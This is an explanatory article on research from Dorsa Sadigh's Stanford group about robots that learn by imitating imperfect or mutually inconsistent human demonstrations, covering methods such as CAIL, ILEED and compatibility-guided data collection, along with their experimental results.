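# Dorsa Sadigh on learning from imperfect and inconsistent human demonstrations

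## Why imitation learning depends on who demonstrates

Dorsa Sadigh is an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering at Stanford University and a senior fellow at its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. *Early Career Spotlight*, a robotics conference's page of speaker biographies, also lists her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Stanford's *Dorsa Sadigh* profile lists her as on partial leave until the end of May 2027. She leads the Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (Stanford ILIAD), which says it "develops algorithms for AI agents that safely and reliably interact with people". Part of the group's work concerns robots that learn by copying people, particularly what goes wrong when the people are not very good at the task, or when they are all good at it but do it differently.

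### Learning by copying

An engineer who wants a robot arm to hang up a wrench could program the motion by hand. She could also define a reward, a number that measures how well the arm is doing, and have the arm try different motions until the number goes up. In imitation learning, a person instead does the task, often by steering the robot through it, and a computer trains on the recording.

Some vocabulary first. The state is the situation at one instant (the angles of the arm's joints, say, and the position of the wrench), and the action is the command that goes to the motors at that instant. One state with its action makes a state-action pair, and a whole run of them from start to finish is a demonstration, or trajectory. Training turns a pile of demonstrations into a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. Cao (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect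 Demonstrations*, a Stanford doctoral thesis that Sadigh supervised, scores a policy by its expected return, the average total reward it collects:

$$\eta_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. In standard imitation learning, researchers use the reward only to evaluate the finished policy. The training data contain states and actions but no rewards.

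The simplest way to train is behavioral cloning, which treats the whole thing as ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of problem as labeling photographs. The state is the input and the person's action is the right answer. When actions are continuous, like a steering angle, training looks for the network settings $\theta$ that minimize the average squared error over the demonstrations $D$:

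$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2$$

Training compares the network's action with the person's at every recorded moment, squares the difference, and adjusts the network to make the average as small as possible. When there are only a few discrete actions, the penalty is usually $-\log \pi(a|s)$ instead, as Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) set out in *Ratatouille* for a robot that drives among pedestrians. The method can work surprisingly well. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a project in which a hiker wore cameras along a forest trail and researchers trained a network to predict the hiker's walking direction from the images. A small quadrotor then flew down the trail using the network's output.

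When the policy runs on its own, it makes small errors. Each one leaves the robot slightly off from where a person would have been, and the next prediction starts from there. This drift is called distribution shift. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes it in simulated highway driving, where the errors compound until the car reaches states that human drivers rarely visit, so the data contain almost no information about what to do there. *Model-based Behavioral Cloning with Future Image Similarity Learning* (2019) reports that a cloned policy often produces essentially random actions for images unlike its training samples.

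A small risk at each step can make failure likely over a whole task. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance per step of entering an unfamiliar state from which it can't recover. A short manipulation task lasts about 150 steps, so the chance of completing it without entering such a state is $0.99^{150}$, or about 22%.

So the demonstrator determines both what the policy learns to do and which states it has data for. If an expert never makes mistakes, the demonstrations won't include any recoveries from them.

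### The expert who isn't there

Standard imitation learning assumes that every demonstration comes from one optimal expert. Cao writes this as $\pi_d = \pi^*$, where $\pi_d$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. If that holds, copying the demonstrator solves the task, even though the learner has no reward to optimize.

People mostly don't give optimal demonstrations. Cao attributes this to the limits of human rationality and the difficulty of controlling robots with many joints. Someone who has picked up cans all their life may struggle to do it when they have to move a gripper with a phone while watching a video feed. The same person may also act differently in the same state, because the control device, their earlier actions and the history of the attempt can all affect what they do next, as Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters in Learning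 from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Different people also have different habits.

Behavioral cloning has no way to account for imperfect or inconsistent demonstrations. Its squared error measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, and it weights a missed grasp the same as a clean one.

### Clumsy, different, or impossible

In a suboptimal demonstration, the demonstrator does the task worse than it could be done, or fails at it. One example is a driver who gets into a parking space on the third attempt. Cao's example is a robot that takes a longer path than necessary when reaching for an object. Such demonstrations usually have some value, since the driver's last attempt was fine and parts of the long path may be too. Cao is interested in cases where good demonstrations are too scarce for researchers to throw the rest away.

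A demonstration can be flawless and still be infeasible for the learner. A tall adult can show a small child how to take a jar off the top shelf, but the child can't reach that high. In the thesis, the demonstrator is a robot arm with seven joints that can move anywhere in three-dimensional space, and the learner is an arm with three joints that can only move in a plane. The learner can reproduce only some of the demonstrator's motions. Cao distinguishes infeasible demonstrations from cross-domain demonstrations, which also come from a different body but have a counterpart in the learner's own movements.

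Cao's scheme does not include heterogeneous demonstrations, which differ from the other kinds because there may be nothing wrong with any single one. One person folds a shirt sleeves first, another folds it in half and then folds the sleeves, and both shirts come out fine. Scoring each demonstration by its return would give both full marks. The problem arises only when a single policy has to learn from both people.

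### How two good answers make a bad one

Imagine a wheeled robot heading straight at a pillar. One person always steers around it on the left, another always on the right. Write the steering action as a number from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right), and suppose each person supplied half of the data. In the state where the pillar is dead ahead, a policy that outputs $x$ has an average squared error of

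$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 = x^2 + 1$$

which is smallest at $x = 0$. That is straight into the pillar. The crash has an error of 1, while copying either person exactly has an error of 2. Nobody made a mistake in any demonstration, and training worked as intended.

More data from the same two people won't fix this, because the average stays the same. An uneven split helps only if it is large enough. If a fraction $p$ of the data goes left, the best output is $1 - 2p$. Suppose the robot needs at least half lock to clear the pillar. With 70% of the data going left, the policy steers at −0.4 and still hits the pillar. At least 75% of the data must go the same way for the robot to clear it.

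Changing the loss function solves only part of the problem. *Model-based Behavioral Cloning with Future Image Similarity Learning* uses absolute error, which leads to the median action instead of the mean, so if 70% of the demonstrations go left, the policy turns fully left. But when the demonstrations are evenly split, every output from −1 to +1 has the same error, so the policy may still crash. A better idea is to have the network output a probability distribution with two peaks and sample an action from it. This can work, but a policy that samples at each step with no memory of the previous sample may start left and then swerve right.

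### One good operator against six mixed ones

The pillar is a toy example, but the RoboMimic dataset, which Mandlekar and colleagues built for their 2021 study, offers evidence from real people. Six operators used smartphones to control simulated robot arms over the internet, some from thousands of miles away from the server. The researchers graded two operators as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse". On most tasks, each of the six gave 50 demonstrations, 300 in all. For comparison, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of the same tasks.

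On the easiest task, lifting a cube, plain behavioral cloning succeeded every time with either dataset. On moving a can between bins, it succeeded 95.3% of the time with the single operator's data and 86.0% with the larger mixed set. The gap was widest on Square, where the arm must pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod. The table gives the Square results from Mandlekar and colleagues for plain cloning and for a version whose network has a memory of recent steps.

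| Who demonstrated | Demonstrations | Average length (steps) | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 151 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 269 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Two "better" | 100 | 185 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Two "okay" | 100 | 265 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Two "worse" | 100 | 357 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| "Better" and "okay" | 200 | 225 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
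| "Better" and "worse" | 200 | 271 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

With plain cloning, policies trained on 200 demonstrations from one good operator scored 26 points higher than policies trained on 300 from the mixed group. Training on data from the two "better" operators alone, a third of the group's data, also gave better results than training on all of it. The mixed-data policies did worse than the single-operator policies even though the researchers gave them 500 steps to finish instead of 400. The gap remained when the policies used camera images instead of exact object positions (62.0% against 46.0% for plain cloning).

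Whether a clumsy demonstration helps or hurts depends partly on the learner. In the last column, adding the "worse" pair to the "better" pair lowered plain cloning's score by 12 points but raised the score of the version with memory by 7. The single operator's demonstrations still gave better results than every mixture, including those of equal size.

The study also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from clumsiness and how much from variety, because the single operator was both faster than the group and, being one person, presumably more consistent. Mandlekar and colleagues think both matter. They found some indirect evidence that variety does. When they took the version with memory and replaced its multi-peaked output with a single predicted action, success on the mixed datasets dropped, by as much as 58% in relative terms on a two-armed task. This is roughly what we would expect from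 the pillar example.

These percentages are all generous, because the researchers tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its best result. When they instead chose the policy with the lowest prediction error on held-out data, or the last one, success fell by 10% to 100% of its best value, so low prediction error didn't guarantee good performance.

Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards, such as labels for which recorded demonstrations succeeded, to work out which actions to keep. One such algorithm, BCQ, did well on recordings from machines of mixed skill but badly on human data. With the machine recordings, it lifted the cube 91.3% of the time, against 65.3% for plain cloning. On the Square task, it succeeded 50.0% of the time with the single operator's demonstrations and 14.0% with the group's.

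The researchers then made the test about as easy as they could. One experienced operator demonstrated the can task twice from each of 100 starting positions, once properly and once by tossing the can out of the robot's workspace. An algorithm that receives success labels should easily tell these apart. But BCQ, which had the labels, succeeded 44.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% for plain cloning, which didn't. The best of the six algorithms reached 75.3%. Cloning with memory was close to perfect when trained on only 100 good demonstrations of the same task, so deleting the bad half by hand would have worked better than training any of the six algorithms on the mixed set.

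Sadigh's group has worked on the demonstration data in several ways. Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning, a 2021 method that Cao's thesis also covers, keeps all the demonstrations but learns a weight for each state-action pair, so that poor ones count for less. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022), Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues guided operators toward demonstrations that fit those already collected. In later papers on Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* list, from *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) onward, the group has tried to measure what makes a dataset good and to select data accordingly.

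## Weighting demonstrations of unequal quality

Deleting bad demonstrations works if someone knows which ones are bad and enough good ones remain. But in a case like the driver who parks on the third attempt, it discards the successful attempt along with the two failed ones. Weighting individual state-action pairs avoids this, but finding the weights is hard.

### Asking people for scores or rankings

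One option is to have people score the data. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) define a confidence score $r(x)$ as the probability that a state-action pair $x$ came from an optimal policy. They argue that scoring is easier than demonstrating, since a basketball fan can recognize good play without being able to play well. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs is optimal, each pair should be weighted by $r(x)/\alpha$. In a dataset that is one-third optimal, a pair with a score of 0.9 counts 2.7 times, and one with a score of 0.1 counts 0.3 times.

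Their method 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning) trains a classifier on the scored pairs, uses it to predict scores for the rest, and then imitates the weighted data. With scores for only 20% of the pairs, it did much better than unweighted imitation on simulated movement tasks. But the scores came from another classifier instead of human labelers. A human would have to decide whether a single command to a robot's joints was 70% or 80% likely to be optimal, which sounds difficult and tedious.

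Ranking whole trajectories is easier. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked trajectories, then trains a policy to maximize that reward. Because T-REX doesn't copy the demonstrators' actions, it can outperform every demonstration in its training data. In the Atari game Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX scored 221.

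The rankings have to be mostly right, though. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still worked when up to about 15% of the pairwise comparisons were wrong. When Brown and colleagues paid crowd workers to compare videos of Atari play, the workers' majority choices matched the true scores only 63% to 88% of the time. T-REX trained on these rankings still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

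### A weight for every moment

Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning, or CAIL, uses a few rankings to learn the weights. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, give every state-action pair a confidence $\beta(s,a)$, which multiplies how often the pair appears in the training data:

$$p_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \beta(s,a)\, p_d(s,a)$$

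Here $p_d$ is the distribution of pairs in the original demonstrations and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the distribution that the robot imitates. The best weights give the imitated policy the highest expected return. CAIL weights individual moments rather than whole demonstrations, so it could in principle keep the driver's third attempt and ignore the first two.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so the researchers rescale them to an average of 1. For example, if two pairs have raw weights of 0.9 and 0.1, dividing by their average of 0.5 gives 1.8 and 0.2. The first pair still counts nine times as much as the second, and the total weight is the same as in unweighted training.

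With no rewards to calculate expected return from, CAIL uses two losses instead. The inner loss, $L_{\text{in}}$, measures how badly the model imitates the weighted demonstrations. The outer loss, $L_{\text{out}}$, measures how badly the resulting model does on a small amount of separate evaluation data. Training adjusts the model's settings $\theta$ to reduce the inner loss, and the weights $\beta$ to reduce the outer loss. Each round has three steps:

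$$\theta' = \theta_\tau - \mu \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau, \beta_\tau)$$
$$\beta_{\tau+1} = \beta_\tau - \alpha \nabla_\beta L_{\text{out}}(\theta')$$
$$\theta_{\tau+1} = \theta_\tau - \mu \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau, \beta_{\tau+1})$$

The first line computes a trial update by taking one training step with the current weights (here $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes, and this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the fraction above). The second line changes the weights in the direction that would have lowered the trial model's outer loss. The third line goes back to $\theta_\tau$ and takes the real step with the new weights.

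The trial is necessary because the weights don't appear in the outer loss at all. They affect it only by changing what the model learns. If $\ell_i$ is the imitation loss on pair $i$, then, leaving aside the rescaling and a constant factor, the second line amounts to

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \alpha\mu\, \nabla L_{\text{out}}(\theta') \cdot \nabla \ell_i(\theta_\tau)$$

The product at the end is positive when learning from pair $i$ also improves the outer loss, so the pair's weight goes up in that case and down if the outer loss gets worse.

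### What the rankings do

CAIL can use any imitation algorithm that has a suitable outer loss. Zhang and colleagues chose adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains two networks, a discriminator and a policy, against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrators' state-action pairs from the policy's, while the policy practices the task and learns to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. In CAIL's version, a pair with a low weight hardly counts as a demonstration, so the policy gains little by resembling it.

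AIRL also yields a reward function, which the researchers can extract from the discriminator and use to predict the return of any trajectory. The outer loss compares these predictions with a known ranking. The loss is zero if the predicted returns of two trajectories are in the right order, and otherwise equals the gap between them (apart from a tiny smoothed region around zero). For example, if the better trajectory has a predicted return of 5 and the worse one 7, the loss is 2, and the weights shift to favor pairs that would have closed the gap.

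This loss depends only on the order of the predictions, so 7 and 6.9 would satisfy it as well as 7 and −100. It applies to the learned reward rather than the robot's behavior, so the policy benefits only indirectly.

### What the proofs cover

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems. According to the first, the outer loss never goes up from one round to the next, as long as it is smooth, the step size $\mu$ is small enough, and the two losses pull the model in similar directions:

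$$\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\theta_{\tau+1})^\top \nabla L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_{\tau+1}) \ge C\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_{\tau+1}) \rVert^2$$

The condition is demanding because it requires that better imitation of the weighted demonstrations also improve the ranking. The proof assumes that the model skips any update for which the condition fails. This guarantees that the outer loss won't rise, but the model learns nothing if the gradients never align.

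The second theorem gives a convergence rate. Over $T$ rounds, the smallest expected squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. A gradient near zero means that small changes to the weights no longer help much. This guarantees the best weights only if the outer loss is convex in the weights (shaped like a single bowl), and there's no particular reason to expect that when the loss depends on the weights through a neural network.

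The second theorem is also weaker than it looks, because the gradient it bounds would shrink with $T$ even if the weights never changed. The weights affect the outer loss only through a trial step of size $\mu$, and the proof shows that the gradient is therefore at most a constant times $\mu$. The theorem sets $\mu$ proportional to $1/T$. The case for CAIL thus depends on the experiments.

### Four tasks, ten ranked trajectories

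The researchers tested CAIL on four tasks. In Reacher, a simulated two-link arm moves its tip to a target. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot runs as fast as it can in one direction. In the other two, a simulated robot arm and a real one each pick up a bottle, move it around an obstacle and put it on a platform. Each task had 200 demonstrations, from near-optimal to useless, and the researchers ranked ten of them (5%).

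The table shows average returns and, for the real arm, success rates over 100 trials, from the *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021). Higher values are better. GAIL is an older adversarial method that, like plain AIRL, treats all demonstrations as equally good.

| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm | Real arm success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
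| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −62.9 | −34.3 | 100% |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −120.6 | −52.4 | 83% |
| AIRL, no weights | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237.0 | −597.8 | 33% |
| GAIL | −60.9 | 998 | −527.6 | −532.9 | 20% |
| T-REX | −66.4 | −1,868 | −1,933.9 | −2,003.7 | 0% |
| Optimal policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35.4 | −31.1 | |

CAIL has the best average on every task. The fairest comparison is with unweighted AIRL, which uses the same underlying algorithm. On the real arm, CAIL succeeded every time and unweighted AIRL succeeded a third of the time. (The large negative returns come from a penalty of 2,000 for dropping the bottle or hitting the obstacle.) CAIL also gave higher average weights to demonstrations from better sources, as expected if it works for the reason its designers think it does.

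CAIL's lead over 2IWIL was not statistically significant on two of the four tasks, Ant (p = 0.14) and the simulated arm (p = 0.097). For the other two, the paper reports significant gains over the "closest baseline", which it names as T-REX for Reacher and AIRL for the real arm, but 2IWIL is much closer to CAIL on both in the table. "Closest" may mean the method with the largest p-value, because T-REX and AIRL varied a lot between runs on those tasks. A rough t-test from the published averages and spreads, assuming five runs per method, gives p < 0.001 for CAIL's lead over 2IWIL on both tasks, so those gains are probably real.

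The baselines were at a disadvantage, however. 2IWIL needs confidence scores, but Zhang and colleagues had only rankings, so they spaced scores evenly from 0 for the worst ranked trajectory to 1 for the best. They acknowledge that these scores are probably inaccurate. T-REX had to learn a reward function from ten ranked trajectories. With all 200 ranked, its return on Reacher improved to −27.2. The experiments show that CAIL makes good use of a handful of rankings, but they provide little evidence of how it would compare with 2IWIL if 2IWIL had accurate scores.

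Even a handful may be more than CAIL needs. When the researchers ranked only two of the 200 Reacher trajectories, CAIL's return was −8.0, about the same as with all of them ranked (−7.8). This is impressive but a bit odd, because two trajectories make only one comparison, and whenever the learned reward has them in the right order, the outer loss is zero and the weights stop changing. It's hard to see how one comparison could teach CAIL good weights for 10,000 state-action pairs. Maybe the sources in this dataset differ so much that one comparison is enough to separate them. Training CAIL on a deliberately wrong ranking would have helped settle this, but the researchers didn't try it.

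They also removed all the optimal demonstrations from the Ant data. CAIL still did best, this time with a significant lead over 2IWIL (p = 0.0067). Plain AIRL improved at first and then got worse, ending near the average return of all the demonstrations. Methods that rely on most demonstrations being good cannot handle a dataset like this. CAIL still needs some useful behavior in the data, and it assumes that the demonstrator's body moves in the same way as the learner's.

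### Demonstrators who weren't people

None of the demonstrations came from ordinary human users. For Reacher and Ant, the researchers used the method of Wu and colleagues. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning, saved it at four points during training, and took a fifth of the demonstrations from each saved version and the finished policy. For the robot arms, they hand-crafted demonstrations ranging from near-perfect paths to detours and collisions. In the appendix, they marked the questions about human subjects as not applicable.

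A half-trained policy is a strange substitute for a clumsy person because it is probably bad in much the same way from start to finish, whereas a person with a phone controller might reach smoothly for the bottle, fumble the grasp twice and then carry on perfectly. The best reason to weight each moment is to separate the fumble from the rest. The published weights are averages for each source, so they show that CAIL can distinguish good sources from bad ones, but not that it can find the good parts of a bad demonstration. A ranking also doesn't help when two demonstrations are equally good but incompatible.

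The rankings were also unusually accurate because the researchers knew the true reward and could rank trajectories by it. By comparison, crowd workers watching Atari games got up to 37% of their comparisons wrong. With only ten ranked trajectories, a few mistakes could matter a lot.

Even a perfectly reliable person has to decide what "better" means. In the bottle task, someone in a hurry might prefer a quick path that barely misses the obstacle, while someone more careful might prefer a wide detour. CAIL would learn different weights from the same demonstrations depending on who ranked them. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar worry about confidence scores, since a cautious person may give lower scores than an optimistic one. Rankings remove the disagreement about scale, but the standard for what is good still comes from outside the demonstrations.

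AIRL is also slow because its policy learns by practicing, and a training run on the real arm took about 39 hours on average. Behavioral cloning needs no practice, and researchers can weight its data too. *SARM* (2025) does this for long manipulation tasks, weighting each action with a pre-trained reward model that works from camera images.

### Knowing who instead of how good

Sadigh's group soon tried to do without the rankings. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILEED, which instead needs only a record of who gave each demonstration and trains entirely on recorded data.

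ILEED learns a list of numbers $\omega_i$ for each demonstrator, which stands for their skills, and a list $f(s)$ for each state, which stands for the skills that the state requires. Multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the results and squashing the total into the range from 0 to 1 gives the demonstrator's expertise in that state, $\rho_i(s)$. When there are a limited number of possible actions $|A|$, the model assumes that the demonstrator acts according to

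$$\pi_i(a|s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a|s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

A demonstrator with expertise 1 follows the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and one with expertise 0 picks actions at random. For continuous actions, lower expertise means a wider spread around the optimal action. Training adjusts the policy and the expertise estimates together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

In an example from the paper, a skilled demonstrator in one state chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and an unskilled one with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Cloning averages the two to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. ILEED can instead model the unskilled demonstrator as following the skilled policy with an expertise of about 0.14, so it recovers the skilled policy.

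Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Beliaev and colleagues tested their method, ILEED, on real people's demonstrations, using RoboMimic's Square task, which has three grades of operator. ILEED averaged 66.4% success over seven combinations of operators, against 61.6% for cloning with memory. It did better on six of the combinations and tied at 78.0% on the seventh, the full dataset. Across all their experiments, simulated and human, the researchers count ILEED as better in 21 of 23 settings.

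On Square, ILEED gained about 7 or 8 points when both operators came from the same grade, 3 or 4 points when the data mixed two grades, and nothing when it mixed all three. If the benefit came from telling skilled people from unskilled ones, the mixed datasets should have gained the most. The single-grade datasets were also the smallest, so they may have left more room for improvement, and each ILEED result is an average of only three training runs. Still, these results are only weak evidence that the expertise estimates are responsible for the gains.

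There is better evidence that ILEED's expertise estimates reflect skill. The researchers trained ILEED on chess endgames from an online database, with the players divided into five groups by rating. ILEED didn't receive the ratings, but it ranked the groups correctly, with estimated expertise rising from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest.

ILEED's main weakness is its assumption that poor skill shows up as noise. An operator who grips the nut too close to the edge in the same way every time is consistent, and the model has no way to identify consistent behavior as unskilled. If most operators share the habit, the policy will probably learn it. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of poor skill is simple and suggest richer ones for future work.

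Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) built one such model, IRLEED, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. It gives each demonstrator a level of randomness and also a bias, because a demonstrator may consistently pursue a slightly wrong goal. With demonstrations that combined expert computer play and recordings of human players, IRLEED scored 910 on Space Invaders against ILEED's 802, and 9,336 on Q\*bert against 5,511. Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that IRLEED finds the true goal.

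In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that every demonstrator mixes the same two kinds of behavior, optimal and suboptimal, in different proportions. They place no limit on how systematic the suboptimal behavior can be. Their method uses the demonstrators' identities to separate the two kinds. But swapping the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" would fit the data equally well, so the method still needs an expert to answer at least one question to determine which is which.

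## Guiding people to give demonstrations that fit together

CAIL and related methods sort through demonstrations after they have been collected. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) instead tried to improve the data during collection. They mainly targeted demonstrations that are each fine on their own but conflict with one another, a problem that ranking by quality can't solve.

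### Across then down, or down then across

Their example is a robot arm that has to pick up a round nut and put it on a peg. One person moves the gripper across the table until it's above the nut and then lowers it, while another lowers it first and then moves it across. Both reach the nut, and probably neither thought about the choice.

As in the pillar example, a policy trained on both people's data may average the two routes and move the arm down a slanted path that nobody demonstrated. But networks don't always average the routes evenly. Gandhi and colleagues describe a policy that fits the first person's demonstrations for most of the task but overfits to the second person's in a few places. A policy that switches routes partway through can fail badly, even if each route works from start to finish.

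Adding a few demonstrations can make a policy much worse. In Hammer Placement, one of the paper's simulated tasks, an arm opens a drawer and puts a hammer inside. A policy trained on 25 demonstrations, mostly complete runs by one proficient operator, succeeded 24.7% of the time. When the researchers added five demonstrations from another person and retrained the policy, success fell to 4.0%. This is a serious problem for any robot that learns from a series of people who each add a small batch of data.

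### Scoring an action against the base policy

The base policy is the one trained on the first operator's demonstrations. An ideal compatibility score would predict how well this policy will do after retraining on new data, without actually retraining it. Gandhi and colleagues approximate this score with two numbers calculated for each new state-action pair.

One is $e$, the squared error between the new action and the action that the base policy predicts, averaged over the dimensions of the action. A small error counts as high likelihood. The other is $n$, the novelty of the state. The base policy is really five networks trained on the same demonstrations. They usually agree in states that the demonstrations cover well and disagree elsewhere, so the researchers use the standard deviation of the five predictions as the novelty. The compatibility score is then

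$$\mathcal{M} = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \dfrac{e}{\lambda}\right) & \text{when } n < \eta \\[2ex] 1 & \text{when } n \ge \eta \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the error at which the score reaches 0, and $\eta$ is the novelty at which a state stops counting as familiar.

On the Square Nut task, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and $\eta$ is 0.05. In a familiar state, an action with an error of 0.1 scores $1 - 0.1/0.4 = 0.75$, and an action with an error of 0.5 scores 0. In a state with a novelty of 0.08, which is above $\eta$, every action scores 1. The score is meant to keep new people's demonstrations consistent with the base policy in familiar states while accepting almost any data in novel ones.

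The researchers set the thresholds using one demonstration they knew to be compatible and one they knew to be incompatible. Someone therefore has to find an example of each before using the measure on a new task.

The score measures agreement with the base policy rather than quality. A clever shortcut through familiar states scores 0 if it's far from what the base policy would do. A bad habit scores 1 if the new person shares it with the first operator. The score also works only if the first operator is consistent. If half the base demonstrations in the pillar example went left and half went right, all five networks would learn to steer straight ahead, and because they agreed with each other, the state would count as familiar. With Square Nut's thresholds, swerving hard left would then score 0 and driving into the pillar would score 1.

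### Filtering recorded demonstrations

Gandhi and colleagues first tested the measure as a filter on existing recordings. For Square Nut, they started with 50 demonstrations from RoboMimic's proficient operator and added 50 from one other operator at a time. For Round Nut, they added 10 demonstrations to a base of 30, and for Hammer Placement, they added 5 to a base of 25. The table compares success rates after training with all of the new data and with only the compatible part, in percent and averaged over three training runs.

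| Source of the new data | Square Nut, all | Square Nut, filtered | Round Nut, all | Round Nut, filtered | Hammer, all | Hammer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 38.7 | | 13.3 | | 24.7 | |
| Operator 1 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| Operator 2 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| Operator 3 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Operator 4 | 27.3 | 37.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

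On the two nut tasks, Operator 1 gave the base demonstrations, and more data from the same person helped a lot. Operator 4's data lowered success on Square Nut from 38.7% to 27.3%, and filtering brought it back up to 37.3%.

The filter did much less for Hammer Placement. Gandhi and colleagues write that it leads to performance "at least as good, if not much better than the base policy", but with data from Operators 3 and 4 the filtered policies succeeded 12.0% and 4.0% of the time, against 24.7% for the base policy. Deleting all five demonstrations would have worked better. One possible reason is that the filter gives every action a passing score of 1 in states that the base demonstrations don't cover. Someone who takes a different route soon reaches such states, so the filter could remove the start of the detour and keep the rest.

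### Would a better network solve it?

Incompatible data remained a problem even when Gandhi and colleagues used policies that can represent several good answers. They tried a network whose output has two peaks, one for each operator, and an ensemble of networks with a memory of recent steps. On Square Nut, the networks with memory succeeded 30.7% of the time with the base data alone and 10% to 11% after the researchers added data from Operator 2, 3 or 4, a bigger drop than the simple networks had. There were exceptions. For example, on Hammer Placement, adding Operator 3's data slightly raised the success rate of the networks with memory, from 43.3% to 48.0%.

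Better networks might still solve the problem, because the researchers tested memory and multi-peaked outputs separately. The two-peaked network had no memory, so it could start on one route and switch to the other. The networks with memory predicted a single action, so they could still average the two routes. The version that did best on RoboMimic's mixed data had both features, but also more demonstrations to learn from.

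### What the operator sees

The guided interface uses the same score during recording. It works as follows:

1. The operator reads a description of the task and practices for three episodes.
2. The interface plays five examples from the base demonstrations, so that the operator can see the first person's style.
3. The operator records a demonstration. A green light means that the current action is compatible and a red light means that it isn't.
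4. If the number of pairs with a score of 0 exceeds 5% of the demonstration's length, the interface rejects the demonstration. In a typical Round Nut demonstration of about 88 steps, five such pairs are enough.
5. After a rejection, the interface replays the three segments with the worst average scores, next to a base demonstration that passes through similar states. The operator then tries again.

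This continues until the operator has recorded enough acceptable demonstrations. The researchers then retrain the policy on the old and new data together. Gandhi and colleagues think seeing the two versions side by side helps people find where they went wrong, which just being told that a demonstration was rejected wouldn't do.

### Three user studies

The researchers compared guided operators with unguided ones, who had the same practice but no examples or feedback. For Round Nut, they randomly assigned 16 people to one condition or the other, and each gave 10 demonstrations. For Hammer Placement, four people each gave five demonstrations without guidance and then five with it. Another four people did the same with a real robot arm, moving it by hand to carry a pan to a plate and tip out a fried egg.

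The table shows success rates in percent, with the standard deviation across people in parentheses.

| Task | People | Base policy | Unguided | Unguided, then filtered | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round Nut | 16 | 13.3 | 9.6 (4.6) | 9.7 (4.2) | 15.7 (6.0) |
| Hammer Placement | 4 | 24.7 | 20.8 (15.7) | 22.0 (15.5) | 31.8 (16.3) |
| Food plating (real) | 4 | 60.0 | 30.0 (17.3) | | 85.0 (9.6) |

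On all three tasks, unguided demonstrations made the average policy worse than the base policy, and guided ones made it better. Filtering the unguided data afterwards helped little. In food plating, the base operator tipped the pan forward, but some people without guidance tipped it sideways. One of the resulting policies moved sideways and forward at once and failed to deliver the egg.

Round Nut has the best design, because of its random assignment, and the smallest gap between the guided and unguided groups. A rough t-test on the published results for each person gives p ≈ 0.03, so the difference is probably real. But the guided group's lead over the base policy is only 2.4 points (p ≈ 0.3), and two of its eight members made the policy worse. Ten more demonstrations from the original operator raised success to 26.7%, so demonstrations from guided participants were still a poor substitute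 for more of the operator's own.

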